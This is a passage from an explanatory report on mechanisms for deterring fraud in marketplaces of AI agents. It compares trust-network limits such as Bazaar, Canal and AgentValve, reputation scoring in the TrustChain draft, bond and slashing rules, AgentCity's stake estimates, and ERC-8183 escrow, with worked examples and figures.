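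Bazaar's main practical problem was speed. In the clothes category, whose network had 5.5 million links, one check took an average of 6.3 seconds of computing time. This was already almost three times as fast as a plain search, because Bazaar searched the high-capacity links first.

*Canal* (Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, 2012) cuts the time to a few thousandths of a second by not searching for every possible chain. It picks some members at random as landmarks and works out in advance a short route from every member to its nearest landmarks. To connect a buyer and a seller, it joins their routes at a landmark they share. It keeps choosing new landmarks in the background so that the routes reflect recent trades and no landmark's links stay congested for long.

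On the eBay data, Canal was between 785 and 2,329 times as fast as Bazaar's own search, though the times for Bazaar came from a different computer. With about twice as many landmarks, it found enough capacity for 94% to 98% of the purchases that the full search would have allowed. Canal can miss existing chains and so turn away some honest buyers, but its mistakes don't raise the limit on fraud, because it never uses capacity that doesn't exist. In 2012, Viswanath and colleagues knew of no real website that had deployed Bazaar or any related system.

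### AgentValve from entry to payment

Bazaar relies on a marketplace that sees every trade and maintains the network. Agents that find each other through A2A and pay through x402 have no such marketplace. AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, moves Bazaar's rules into a smart contract.

Its links have a direction, and a link from E to B gives the amount for which E trusts B to deliver. Buyers pay first in this system, so they bear the risk, and the chain of trust has to run from buyer to seller. In the IOU example, the seller worked first, so the chain ran from seller to buyer.

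AgentValve gets its first links from *trust roots*, a set of agents that it assumes to be honest. The contract gives these roots links of fixed capacity to selected agents. A new seller can buy capacity from a root. If it pays a fee of 50 dollars, the root's link to it grows by 50 dollars, as long as the root's budget for such links allows it. The root doesn't vet the seller, and the fee is nonrefundable. A seller that steals 50 dollars through that link has already paid 50 dollars for it, so a single theft brings no profit. Honest sellers pay the same fee, which is the drawback that Friedman and Resnick found in any charge for a new name. A new buyer, which has no links of its own, can make its first purchase using a root's link to the seller.

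For later purchases, the buyer needs a route to the seller. It can search the public record of links itself or ask a *pathfinder*, a service that runs the search outside the blockchain, where computing is cheap. Nobody has to trust the pathfinder, because the contract checks that the request comes from the buyer's owner, that every link on the route exists and has enough free capacity, and that the amounts add up to the price. The contract also limits each chain to at most Hmax links and caps the number of chains that can share one payment.

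If any check fails, the contract does nothing. Otherwise, it sends the money straight from buyer to seller and reserves the capacity in a single step, so two payments can't claim the same capacity.

The contract must later release exactly the amount it reserved on each link. Storing the list of these amounts on a blockchain is expensive, so the contract keeps only a short digital fingerprint of the list, and whoever reports the outcome supplies the list again. In the tests, payments cost up to 40.8% less this way than when the contract stored the whole list.

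### E pays C through B

In Zhang and colleagues' example, E pays C 5 units through B. Suppose E trusts B for 10 units, B trusts C for 10, and E has no link to C.

| | E's link to B | B's link to C | E's link to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | 10 | 10 | none |
| After the payment, before E reports | 5 free, 5 reserved | 5 free, 5 reserved | none |
| After positive feedback | 10 | 10 | 5 |
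| After neutral feedback, or none by the deadline | 10 | 10 | none |
| After negative feedback | 5 | 5 | none |

If E gives C positive feedback, E can then buy from C directly, for up to 5 units at a time. C can also rate E, but the rating matters only if C already has a link to E. In that case, a negative rating reduces the link by up to 5 units.

C keeps the 5 units of money whatever E reports. If C delivered nothing, E loses that money and nobody repays it. In an IOU network, v had to absorb the vanished buyer's debt because v had given the seller its own IOU. B has made no such promise. It loses 5 units of E's trust, which it could have used to sell to E, and 5 units of its own link to C, which it may never have wanted to use again. The contract uses these links without B's consent and pays it nothing for them, so B has little reason to monitor C.

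The loss therefore falls on the buyer, who may know nothing about the seller. C loses 5 units of capacity to sell, but this deters C only if that capacity would have earned it more than the theft did. A bad rating deters sellers in the same way, except that C can't use fake praise to restore lost capacity as it could to repair a rating.

E alone decides whether C cheated. If E complains about good work, C loses capacity but keeps the fee, so a false complaint hurts an honest seller less than forfeiting a bond would. As in Bazaar, any complaint, true or false, also reduces the buyer's capacity.

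### What Zhang and colleagues proved

Let K(t) be the cut capacity at time t, counting both free and reserved capacity on the links from honest agents to the attacker's identities. Let F(t) be the most that honest agents can lose at that moment, both on payments that still await feedback and on any further payments that the contract would let through. Then

F(t) ≤ K(t).

As in an IOU network, every route from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller crosses the cut, no matter how many identities the attacker has. Each payment from such a buyer to such a seller therefore reserves at least its own value on the links across the cut, and no other payment can reserve the same units.

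An attacker can also do damage as a buyer. It can pay an accomplice through a chain of honest agents, get the money back from the accomplice, and complain, which destroys capacity all along the chain. For this it needs a link from one of its own identities to an honest agent. If agents could declare whom they trust, the attacker could create such links for nothing. In AgentValve, it first has to pay an honest seller and give positive feedback. Each unit that it later destroys on that link can take at most Hmax − 1 units on other links with it. If D(t) is the capacity between honest agents that the attacker's complaints have destroyed so far, and P(t) is the total it has paid honest agents, then

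D(t) ≤ (Hmax − 1) × P(t).

With chains of up to six links, an attacker that has spent 100 dollars with honest sellers can destroy at most 500 dollars of capacity. It also keeps whatever it bought.

Zhang and colleagues add that a more careful count lowers the factor to Hmax − 2, or to 1 if chains are limited to two links. This is because a route to an accomplice must end with a link that leaves the honest group, and a payment to an honest seller adds to P(t).

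### Tests on Ethereum data and artificial networks

To test the limit on losses, the researchers attached up to 10,000 false identities to the attacker's part of a network. They compared AgentValve with simple rules that raise the amount a seller can receive as its positive feedback grows. Under those rules, 10,000 identities could take 10,000 times as much money as one, whereas AgentValve let them take no more than a single identity could. The proof already implies this result, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as intended.

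The tests of whether honest payments would get through are more informative. Zhang and colleagues found 12,527 transfers of ether, Ethereum's own currency, between owners of agents on ERC-8004's Ethereum registry from 29 January to 2 August 2026. The transfers were worth about $420,000 in total and formed a network of 1,055 owners and 1,628 links.

The AgentValve paper treats every recorded transfer as a purchase with positive feedback, an assumption it calls optimistic. The records don't show what the transfers were for, and some owners may have been moving money between their own wallets. The network also leaves out stablecoins, which x402 payments normally use.

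They then tried 100 payments of about 12 dollars, the median capacity of a link, or less if the buyer's largest link was smaller.

| Longest chain allowed | Most chains per payment | Payments carried | Blocked only by these limits | Impossible under any limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 links | 1 | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| 6 links | 4 | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| 10 links | 8 | 50% | 6% | 44% |

Every pair tested had at least one chain between them, but fewer than 2% of the possible pairs in the network do. For two owners picked at random, the success rate would be about 1% at best. Trust roots would add links that could connect some of the remaining pairs. Allowing longer chains lets more payments through, but it also lets an attacker destroy more. With chains of up to ten links, the factor Hmax − 1 is nine.

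A network this sparse is also easy to break. Removing the one link that lay on the largest number of shortest chains disconnected 12% of the connected pairs. Removing the top 1% of links by the same measure disconnected 36%, compared with less than 0.5% in an artificial network of 2,048 agents with six outgoing links each. An attacker that chooses its targets well could therefore do far more harm in a young market than the amount of destroyed capacity suggests.

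In artificial networks of 128 to 8,192 agents, 99% to 100% of payment requests succeeded at every size with chains of up to ten links and at least four chains per payment. Splitting payments was important. In the largest network, only 55% of requests succeeded with a single chain, compared with 99% with two. But these networks had evenly spread random links, and a mature market might instead depend on a few central members, as Ripple did on its gateways.

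Popular sellers cause congestion even in a dense network. In one test, agents made 1,600 requests in every block (a batch of transactions added to a blockchain), while the pathfinder used records four blocks old. Every payment succeeded after retries when demand was evenly spread, but only 37% did when it was concentrated on a few links. Reservations lasted just two blocks, or about 24 seconds on Ethereum. A firm that takes a week to check its customer list would keep capacity reserved for much longer.

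A payment over a single link costs between 4 and 21 cents in Ethereum network fees. A payment over one eight-link chain costs 11 to 56 cents, and one split among eight such chains with no links in common costs between 67 cents and $3.36. Submitting feedback adds at most 7 cents. These fees hardly matter for a $100 job, but they are too high for x402's average payment of 32 cents. Posting a review on Base costs about a twentieth of what it does on Ethereum, so payments would probably be cheaper there too.

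Most payments may need only a single link, since 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data went to someone the sender had paid before. But a buyer with a direct link to the seller isn't dealing with a stranger, so the network matters most for payments that cross several links, which take more work to process.

### Repeated fraud, blocked links and dishonest roots

AgentValve limits how much an attacker can steal at any one moment, but not the total it can steal over time. This is because F(t) excludes payments whose outcome is already settled, and K(t) grows whenever the attacker earns positive feedback for an honest job or pays another entry fee.

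Suppose the cleaning agent merges the two J. Smiths and the firm doesn't notice before the deadline for feedback. The contract then releases the capacity, and the agent can sell another bad file through the same links. If the deadline is a week and the cut capacity is 100 dollars, an operator whose bad work always goes unnoticed for that long could take 5,200 dollars in a year without exceeding the limit. If the firm is pleased at first and gives positive feedback, the limit rises. The entry fee doesn't prevent this, because a seller that has paid 50 dollars once can keep reusing its 50-dollar link.

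A later deadline would give buyers more time to find mistakes, but it would also help a malicious buyer tie up the network's capacity. The buyer can reserve capacity along a route, say nothing until the deadline, and reserve it again as soon as the contract releases it. If the seller is an accomplice, the buyer gets its money back each time and pays only the network fees. Zhang and colleagues suggest different deadlines for different services, and they mention earlier proposals to limit how many requests a buyer with little trust can have open at once. They leave both to future work.

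Refunds weaken the limit on destroyed capacity. An attacker can pay an honest seller 100 dollars, give positive feedback and then ask for a refund. The contract doesn't deduct the refund, so the attacker keeps its 100-dollar link. P(t) measures what the attacker has paid, so it can overstate what the attack cost.

Both proofs also assume that the trust roots are honest. A dishonest root could use its links to honest agents, which it never paid for, to destroy capacity. It could also inflate its link to an accomplice by passing the same money back and forth, and new buyers would then rely on that link for their first purchases. As with EigenTrust's pre-trusted list, someone has to choose the roots, and Zhang and colleagues assume that a suitable set exists.

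### Scores without reservations: the TrustChain draft

The proposal in *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) uses similar calculations to score agents, but it doesn't reserve any capacity. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Iftode submitted the draft as an individual, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The June version expires on 11 December 2026.

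It extends a record format that *Trustchain protocol* (Pouwelse, 2018) proposed as an alternative to platforms such as eBay and Uber. Each agent keeps its own numbered series of signed records. For every deal, one side signs a proposal and the other signs a matching acceptance. Each record contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so if an agent rewrites its history, its records will no longer match the copies its partners hold.

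An agent's score is the product of three numbers. One is the share of its records that are intact. Another measures how many partners it has had and reaches its maximum at five. The last depends on the maximum flow of past deals from a set of trusted seed agents, and a flow of zero makes the whole score zero. In Iftode's example, Alice is a seed, Bob has done two deals with her, and Carol has done one deal with Bob. Bob scores 0.13 and Carol 0.03, while ten false identities that deal only with each other score zero. (The formulas don't quite fit together. One caps the flow at 1 and another divides it by 3, so read literally, only a seed could score above one third.)

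The flow counts the number of deals, not their value, so a one-cent deal adds as much as a 100-dollar job. It also doesn't depend on how the deal turned out. If a firm signs the record of a job and then receives a useless file, the signed record still raises the cleaner's score. An agent's score falls to zero if it signs contradictory records, but not if it does bad work.

The draft calculates the flow separately for each agent, so every false identity behind one link can get the full amount. The flow therefore does not limit the total trust that a group of false identities can gain, although Iftode writes that it does. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes this same attack on maximum flow. The false identities can also serve as one another's five partners.

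The draft allows MeritRank as an alternative to maximum flow. MeritRank sends thousands of random walks out from the seeds and scores each agent by how often the walks visit it. Identities behind a single link have to share the walks that cross it. Each walk has a fixed chance of ending at every step, so that a ring of false identities can't trap it. MeritRank also lowers an agent's score if nearly all the walks that reach it pass through the same intermediary.

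Nasrulin and colleagues simulated attacks on about three years of records from the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation whose members vote on how to run a digital currency. The two rules limited the attacker's gain even as it added identities. Giving less weight to old feedback made the attacks more profitable, because the attacker could keep adding identities with fresh feedback.

Iftode's version of MeritRank is weaker than the one in the MakerDAO tests. It has no penalty for agents that depend on a single intermediary, and its walks end with a probability of 15% at each step, compared with 40% in most of those tests. A walk that enters a closed ring of false identities therefore makes an average of 6.7 visits there before ending, instead of 2.5, so the ring gets more than twice as many visits from the same link to an honest agent.

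## Bonds: how large a deposit must be to deter misconduct

A cheat who loses trust links or a good score still keeps the stolen money. A bond puts the cheat's own money at risk through a penalty called *slashing*, which can take some or all of the deposit.

### The basic rule

Let g be what a seller gains by cheating instead of working honestly, S the amount it forfeits, and p the chance that it actually has to pay. Cheating then brings in g − pS on average, so the bond deters it if

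pS > g, or equivalently S > g/p.

The cleaning agent's principal gains 80 dollars by taking the 100-dollar payment and doing nothing. To deter this, the bond must exceed 160 dollars if the principal expects a 50% chance of losing it. At a 90% chance, 89 dollars is enough, but at 10% the bond must exceed 800 dollars. The rule assumes that whoever controls the agent makes this calculation, or that the agent itself reacts to penalties.

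A smaller bond is enough if the cheat also has to give back the gain. The rule then becomes S > g(1 − p)/p, so at even odds of being caught, the bond must exceed 80 dollars instead of 160. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for exposing false records in supply chains, derives both rules and recommends the larger bond wherever nobody can reverse the gain. x402 payments are irreversible, so they call for the larger bond.

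The value of p depends on whether the buyer notices the problem, complains, and convinces whoever judges the dispute, and on whether the bond is still there by then. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) describes an attack in which dishonest validators, the participants who confirm a blockchain's transactions, block penalties until they have withdrawn their deposits. A cleaning agent can escape the penalty without such an attack if the rules let it withdraw its bond before the firm discovers that it merged the two J. Smiths into one customer. Sellers can also lower p by covering for one another, and each must then post a larger bond to be deterred.

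### Many deals and new names

A 160-dollar bond may deter one theft, but an operator who takes 100 dollars in advance from 1,000 firms on the same day gains 80,000 dollars and loses only 160. Each firm can check that the bond exists, but none can safely rely on it. The g in the rule therefore has to be the total gain from all the deals the seller could cheat on before the penalty takes effect.

One remedy is to lock a separate part of the bond for each open deal, much as AgentValve reserves trust capacity for each payment. At 160 dollars a deal, an operator needs a bond of 1,600 dollars to have ten deals open at once and 160,000 dollars to have 1,000.

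*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) instead proposes attaching a penalty to every contract and setting a ceiling on the total across an agent's open contracts. The ceiling depends on the agent's worst result in tests of how well it follows instructions, rejects invented facts and handles ethical conflicts, and it falls as those results get older. But the registration record identifies the agent's software and training, not its principal, so an operator could certify ten copies and get ten ceilings. The ceiling also doesn't ensure that anyone has the money to pay the penalties.

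If every deal needs its own bond, a cheat gains nothing by whitewashing, or coming back under a new name. It has already lost 160 dollars and must deposit another 160 before the next job. Running a hundred identities doesn't help either, because each needs the same bond for each job. Changing names lets a seller escape a bad rating but not recover a forfeited bond.

### Why a good reputation can make cheating more tempting

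It may seem that a seller with a good record needs a smaller bond, since it has more future business to lose. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that it also has more to steal. Customers bring larger and more frequent jobs to a well-reviewed agent, so at any moment it holds more of their money. Their model uses these quantities:

- v is the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in one period. It rises with the agent's rating and with the amount of evidence behind that rating.
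- θ is the share of v that the agent could steal.
- f is the fee it earns on each dollar of v by working honestly.
- κS is the stake it loses by cheating, as a share of v.
- a is the cost of tying up one dollar of stake for one period, such as lost interest.
- κR is the fixed cost of getting back into business after cheating.

An agent that cheats ends the period with (θ − κS)v − κR. An honest one ends it with (f − aκS)v, minus whatever it spent on doing the work well. Leaving that spending aside, cheating pays better in the current period if

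[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0.

Suppose customers entrust 1,000 dollars to an agent that could steal half of it. The agent earns a 5% fee, would pay 10 dollars to start again, and loses 2% on money it ties up. Without a stake, cheating brings in 490 dollars and honest work 50. Setting the left side of the condition to zero gives κS = 0.44/0.98, or about 45% of the volume. With a stake of 449 dollars, cheating and honest work both bring in about 41 dollars, so a larger stake makes honest work more profitable than cheating.

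If the agent's reputation grows until customers entrust it with 10,000 dollars, the advantage of cheating without a stake rises from 440 dollars to 4,490, and the stake needed to remove that advantage rises to about 4,580. The 449 dollars that the agent deposited when it was small would no longer deter it.

The one-period condition understates the required stake for two reasons. First, it ignores the cost an agent saves by not doing the work well. If that cost is 20 dollars, the stake has to be about 47% of volume. Second, it assumes that every agent that cheats loses its stake. If only half of them do, and the others don't have to start again either, the stake has to be about 93% of volume.

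The condition also ignores future income, which has the opposite effect. In the full model, the agent decides in every period whether to cheat and, if not, how much effort to put into its work. Good work slowly improves its rating. After cheating, it either starts again under a new name or continues with a damaged rating. A dollar in the next period is worth β dollars to the agent today, where β is less than one.

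If ratings change very slowly, honest fees of 50 dollars a period are worth 50/(1 − β). With β at 0.95 that is 1,000 dollars, twice the 500 dollars the agent could steal, so it stays honest without a stake as long as a new name would bring it little business. With β at 0.8 the fees are worth only 250 dollars, and the agent steals the 500. A better reputation increases the fees and the possible theft in the same proportion, so it strengthens whichever incentive is already greater. Under the same conditions, an agent without a stake stays honest when θ is below f/(1 − β). Gatta and his co-authors note that β is closer to one when customers arrive more often, so a busy agent has a stronger reason to protect its name.

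When the model was solved on a computer, larger stakes generally reduced the number of combinations of rating and track record that made cheating worthwhile. In one setting, with θ at 0.7, f at 0.06 and β at 0.9, a stake of 30% of volume left no combination where cheating paid, while the one-period condition would have required 61% for an agent with a perfect reputation. This suggests that the one-period figure can be much too high when sellers care about the future and always lose the stake if they cheat, but the model hasn't been compared with the behaviour of real agents.

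Cheating was also generally worthwhile in fewer cases if the cheat had to start again under a new name (whitewashing) than if it kept the old one, because a long record still attracts customers after one bad review. Whitewashing is a danger mainly where a new name can win business quickly.

### What locked money costs

An honest seller gets its bond back but can't use the money in the meantime. At 10% interest a year, a $160 bond costs the seller about 4 cents a day. That comes to $1.32 if the buyer needs a month to find mistakes, and $16 out of a $20 profit if the buyer needs a year. Bonds are therefore much more expensive for work whose faults appear late than for work that buyers can check quickly.

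A large stake can also make honest sellers less careful. Gatta and colleagues proved that an agent that always works honestly never puts in more effort when its stake rises, and may put in less. Locking up more money makes additional business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to attract customers by doing good work. They advise setting the stake no higher than deterrence requires. If locking the money cost more than the fee, honest work would lose money and a larger stake could encourage cheating. They leave this case for future work.

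### AgentCity's estimate

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) give dollar figures for the bond rule. AgentCity is a proposed marketplace where agents bid for parts of a project and every agent has a human owner on record. Each agent locks a separate stake for each task.

They assume that three agents check a piece of work, that each honest checker has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle manipulation, and that each checker has a 12% chance of colluding with the cheat. If all three are honest, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. With one colluder, it is 75%. With two or three, the colluders win the vote and the chance is zero. Weighting these cases by their probability gives an overall detection rate of 80.5%.

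AgentCity would take only a third of a cheating agent's stake. An agent that could steal the whole value of a $100,000 project therefore has to lock up $100,000/(0.805 × 0.33), or about $376,000. Ruan and Zhang recommend three times as much, about $1.13 million, in case their estimates are wrong. For a task that exposes only 7.5% of the project's value, the stake before tripling is about $28,000.

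| Assumption | Detection rate | Stake for a $100,000 project |
|---|---|---|
| Three checkers, as above | 80.5% | $376,259 |
| Each honest checker notices 33% of the time | 63.0% | $480,887 |
| All three checkers make the same mistakes | 48.0% | $631,145 |
| Five checkers | 93.4% | $324,293 |
| Seven checkers | 97.8% | $309,819 |

Checkers that run on the same language model could well make the same mistakes. The detection formula also overstates the chance of catching a cheat, because it assumes that one honest checker noticing is enough, whereas AgentCity's contract accepts work that two out of three checkers approve. If two checkers have to notice, the same assumptions give a detection rate of about 41% and a stake of about $738,000.

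All these inputs are assumptions, and Ruan and Zhang published the design before they had experimental results. The stakes in their prototype are tiny. The stake for a low-risk task is worth 38 cents, which they calculate deters only thefts of up to about 10 cents.

Bonds can't deter some kinds of misconduct, because the required deposit, g/p, grows without limit as the chance of detection, p, approaches zero. Ruan and Zhang estimate that an automatic check would almost never catch work with the right format but the wrong meaning, while a human reviewer would catch it 70% to 90% of the time. A tidy customer list that merges different people named J. Smith is an example of such work. Better checking raises p, so it can deter misconduct that a larger deposit can't.

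Taking only a third of the stake also triples the amount honest agents must lock up. If AgentCity took the whole stake, a stake of 124,000 dollars would put the same amount at risk. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) found another weakness of partial penalties when operators who run AI models for customers have continued dealings with them. An operator that loses only a share of its bond can stay and cheat again, so a bond large enough for one round may be too small for many. The one-round bond is enough if the relationship ends the first time cheating is detected. In simulations, every operator that cheated strategically lost heavily when the whole bond was taken.

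### Who can't afford a bond

Locking up 376,000 dollars for one day at 10% a year costs about 103 dollars, while Ruan and Zhang say the computing for a typical task costs a dollar or less. They acknowledge that only operators with cheap or idle capital could sensibly take high-risk work, and that established, wealthy firms might end up with most of that work.

The cleaning agent would have a similar problem on a smaller scale. At AgentCity's ratio, a 100-dollar job needs a 376-dollar stake, which is the profit from almost 19 jobs. A careless company with a large bank balance could take a job that a careful programmer with no savings couldn't. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), an earlier paper on a related system, includes a progressive tax meant to stop a few agents from dominating. That might limit the largest operators, but it wouldn't give a newcomer the money for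 its first bond.

Ruan and Zhang suggest as future work that small agents could pool their money and share the losses from slashing. This makes bonds affordable but weakens them. Suppose ten agents contribute equally to the 376,000-dollar stake and one of them steals 100,000 dollars. If AgentCity catches the theft, it takes about 124,000 dollars from the pool. The thief's share of that is 12,400 dollars, and the other nine agents bear the rest. With an 80.5% chance of detection, the thief expects to lose about 10,000 dollars and gains 100,000.

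A pool can reduce this risk by taking the penalty from the culprit's own contribution first, or by admitting only known members. Selecting members is difficult when contributors are strangers. *Staking Pools on Blockchains* (2022) models a market where some pool owners are malicious and the people who entrust money to them can't tell which. *Acurast* (2025), the design of a marketplace for computing power, limits the stake an operator can accept from others relative to its own, partly so that slashing still affects the operator.

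### Money, computing credit or reputation

Money is the most useful deposit for the victim, who can spend it on having the list cleaned again. But locking it up is costly, because the owner could otherwise lend or invest it. Gatta and colleagues suggest using assets with few other uses, or paying interest on the deposit. Interest seems safer, because the owner of an asset with few other uses may not much mind losing it.

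A seller could instead deposit prepaid computing credit, which an honest operator would eventually need anyway. Losing it would hurt a seller that plans to stay in business more than one that is about to disappear. The credit would lose value if computing became cheaper, and it could compensate a victim only if the provider allowed transfers.

A deposit can also guarantee computing power. On Acurast, operators stake tokens behind the capacity they promise and lose some of them for unscheduled downtime. A program can measure whether a machine is running, which avoids most disputes over whether the operator broke its promise. The downtime penalty does not protect against a machine that keeps running but returns bad files.

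Reputation can serve as a deposit too. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (Borjigin, Zhou and He, 2025) describes Chaffer's proposal for AgentBound Tokens, each tied to one agent that can't sell it or give it away. The agent stakes its token, and a program can take the token away for fraud or breaking the rules. The seller needs no savings, but the victim receives nothing, since nobody else can use the token. The loss equals the future business the token would have brought, so it deters misconduct much as a bad rating does. If a new agent can easily get a new token, a seller can again escape the loss by whitewashing, that is, by starting over under a new identity.

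### Wrongful slashing and false accusations

An honest cleaner may merge the J. Smiths by mistake, and a judge may mistake this for fraud or get the facts wrong. The bond rule makes such errors most expensive where cheating is hardest to prove. If a judge catches only one theft in ten, the penalty for an 80-dollar theft has to exceed 800 dollars. An honest seller wrongly penalized 800 dollars on one job in forty loses an average of 20 dollars a job, its entire profit. Honest sellers would leave such a market or raise their prices to cover the risk.

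Automatic penalties are fast, but they apply regardless of why an agent failed. In AgentCity, an agent that fails to submit its proof of work within five minutes loses part of its stake, whether it abandoned the job or lost its internet connection. The system also freezes an agent whose behaviour strays more than two standard deviations from its usual pattern. If ordinary behaviour followed a bell curve, this would stop an honest agent on about 2% to 5% of its tasks. A person then has to decide whether the freeze was justified. The agent doesn't lose its stake immediately, but its work and money are frozen until that decision.

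If forfeited bonds go to the buyer, some buyers will complain about good work. A firm that receives a clean list could keep it and still try to collect the seller's 160-dollar bond. Limiting the payment to the buyer's proven loss would reduce this temptation, and so would requiring a deposit that the buyer loses for a false complaint. Both measures require someone who can tell good work from bad.

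AgentCity sends half of the forfeited money to a common treasury and half to an insurance pool. Buyers therefore gain nothing directly from a false report, but they also have less reason to report a real theft. The forfeited money helps pay for governance rewards, which could give the recipients an interest in more forfeitures.

Rewards for informers create a loophole. If whoever reports a cheat receives half of the bond, an operator that cheats can report itself under another name and recover that half. An accomplice could also pose as a cheated customer and might claim the money before the real victims do. S in the bond rule should therefore include only money the cheat cannot get back.

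### Harms larger than the bond, and the alternative of a credit line

A bond large enough to deter misconduct may be far too small to compensate for the damage. Suppose the cleaning agent saves one dollar by skipping a check, and the resulting error costs the firm 20,000 dollars in misdirected orders. If the firm discovers such errors half the time, a bond of a little over two dollars makes skipping the check unprofitable, because the bond needed for deterrence depends on what the seller gains. If the error happened anyway, the firm would still be about 20,000 dollars short. Requiring a 20,000-dollar bond for a 100-dollar job would drive away nearly every seller, so protection against losses of this size has to come from an insurer or a principal that the firm can sue.

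Credit lines have the same kind of limit, but a newcomer needs little cash to use one if it can find a participant who trusts it, whereas a bond requires only cash. The average participant in the simulated credit network offered its neighbours 1,250 dollars of credit without setting that money aside. It only had to be able to pay if a neighbour defaulted.

Bonds and credit lines also differ in who bears the loss. When an agent cheats, it forfeits its own bond, so the loss falls on the party that chose to cheat, whether the agent or its principal. With a credit line, the loss falls on the neighbour who vouched for the agent, who may have been careless but didn't commit the fraud. But a credit line uses what the neighbour knows about the newcomer, whereas a bond treats careful and reckless sellers alike until something goes wrong.

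Bonds can be combined with trust networks. A member of a network could deposit the 160 dollars on behalf of a new cleaner it knows, and charge a fee for the risk. The cleaner then needs no savings, and the buyer doesn't have to trust the member's promise to pay, because the money is already deposited. The member will do this only if it has some reason to trust the cleaner, such as past work or a contract with the cleaner's principal.

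## Escrow and the problem of who judges the work

A bond penalizes a seller that has already been paid, while escrow withholds the buyer's payment until someone accepts the work.

Without escrow, one side has to go first and trust the other. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, staged faults on x402 that show the risk to each side. Two failed payments left the server unpaid for work it had done without waiting for payment to settle, and two service failures left the buyer with nothing after it had paid in advance.

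With escrow, the cleaning agent can see the firm's 100 dollars before it starts work but can't take the money and disappear. Somebody then has to decide whether the list is clean, and whoever decides controls the 100 dollars.

### ERC-8183 from funding to payment

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, proposed a standard escrow contract for AI agents in February 2026. It was still a draft in late November. The buyer creates a job, sets a deadline and names an *evaluator*, which can be a third party, a smart contract that runs a test, or the buyer itself. The job then moves through some of these six states:

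| State | What has happened | Who can act next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The firm has created the job | The firm can fund or cancel it |
| Funded | The contract holds the 100 dollars | The cleaner can submit work, and the evaluator can reject the job |
| Submitted | The cleaner has posted a reference to its file | Only the evaluator can approve or reject |
| Completed | The evaluator has approved, and the contract has paid the cleaner | Nobody |
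| Rejected | The firm has cancelled an open job, or the evaluator has rejected a funded one and the firm has its money back | Nobody |
| Expired | The deadline has passed, and someone has triggered a refund to the firm | Nobody |

After the deadline, anyone can trigger the refund, even if the cleaner has already submitted a perfect file.

Once the firm has funded the job, it can't take its money back on its own, which protects the cleaner from a buyer who changes its mind. But if the firm is also the evaluator, it can reject the file, keep it anyway and get its 100 dollars back. This is more tempting than making a false complaint in AgentValve, because a complaint there returns no money. A careful seller would check who the evaluator is before starting. Still, an operator that rates agents argued in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread that the buyer should be the default evaluator, because most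 jobs don't need a neutral one.

The cleaner posts no bond, so it loses only the time it spent if it delivers a useless file. The contract stores only a short reference to the file, such as a digital fingerprint, and doesn't check the file's contents.

The evaluator can approve or reject anything, and the specification provides no appeal. If the evaluator does nothing, the firm gets a refund at the deadline and may already have the work.

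The example contract published with the specification has further weaknesses. It pays the evaluator's fee only on approval, so an evaluator that rejects bad work earns nothing. Its administrator can raise the fees on jobs already under way to as much as the whole price, or replace the program entirely. The contract also omits a price check that the specification requires, so a seller could raise the price just before the buyer funds the job, up to the amount the buyer has authorised the contract to withdraw. Other developers can write versions without these flaws.

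### A good test that nobody runs

Sun and colleagues ran the contract on a private test blockchain. The seller had to calculate a document's digital fingerprint, a job that a program can check completely. In some runs, the researchers scripted the evaluator to approve wrong answers, reject right ones or stay silent. The contract paid for all 12 wrong answers and only 8 of the 16 right ones. These results confirm that the contract does whatever the evaluator tells it, but they don't measure how often evaluators cheat, because the evaluator's behavior was scripted.

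The researchers then replaced the evaluator with a program that recalculated the fingerprint. This stopped every payment for a wrong answer, but 8 of the 16 right answers still went unpaid, because only the evaluator's operator could start the program. When the seller could start it too, the contract paid for all 16 right answers.

Most of the evidence about real use comes from people who run such services. One operator said in the *ERC-8183* thread that it had run a similar system outside the blockchain since December 2025, with about 20,000 agents, and that building a reliable evaluator for subjective work had taken many attempts. Another contributor announced there that its evaluator service went live in April 2026. Blockworks' *Virtuals* charts the jobs started on Virtuals, a marketplace with an earlier version of this design, but warns that a started job may never be completed. None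 of this evidence shows how often evaluators approve bad work or refuse good work.

### When both sides put down a deposit

An older kind of escrow has no evaluator. *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* (Goharshady, 2021) analyses a common version. For a 100-dollar purchase, the buyer deposits 200 dollars and the seller deposits 100. After the delivery date, each reports whether the goods arrived. If both say yes, the seller receives 200 dollars and the buyer receives 100. If both say no, each gets its deposit back. If they disagree, the contract destroys all 300 dollars.

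The table shows what each side gains or loses, leaving out the value of the goods and the cost of making them.

| | Seller reports "delivered" | Seller reports "not delivered" |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports "delivered" | Buyer −100, seller +100 | Buyer −200, seller −100 |
| Buyer reports "not delivered" | Buyer −200, seller −100 | Buyer 0, seller 0 |

If each side expects the other to tell the truth, neither gains by lying. Suppose the clean list is worth 150 dollars to the firm, costs the cleaner 80 dollars to produce, and sells for 100 dollars. With truthful reports, the cleaner gains 20 dollars by delivering and nothing by not delivering, while the firm gains 50 dollars if the deal goes through. Honest delivery and payment are therefore an equilibrium as long as the price is above the seller's cost and below the buyer's value.

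However, the payoffs don't depend on whether anything arrived. A seller who has sent nothing can report "delivered" before the buyer reports. The buyer then loses 100 dollars by agreeing with the lie and 200 by telling the truth. Similarly, a buyer who has received the list can report "not delivered" first. The seller then loses its 80 dollars of work if it agrees and 180 dollars if it doesn't.

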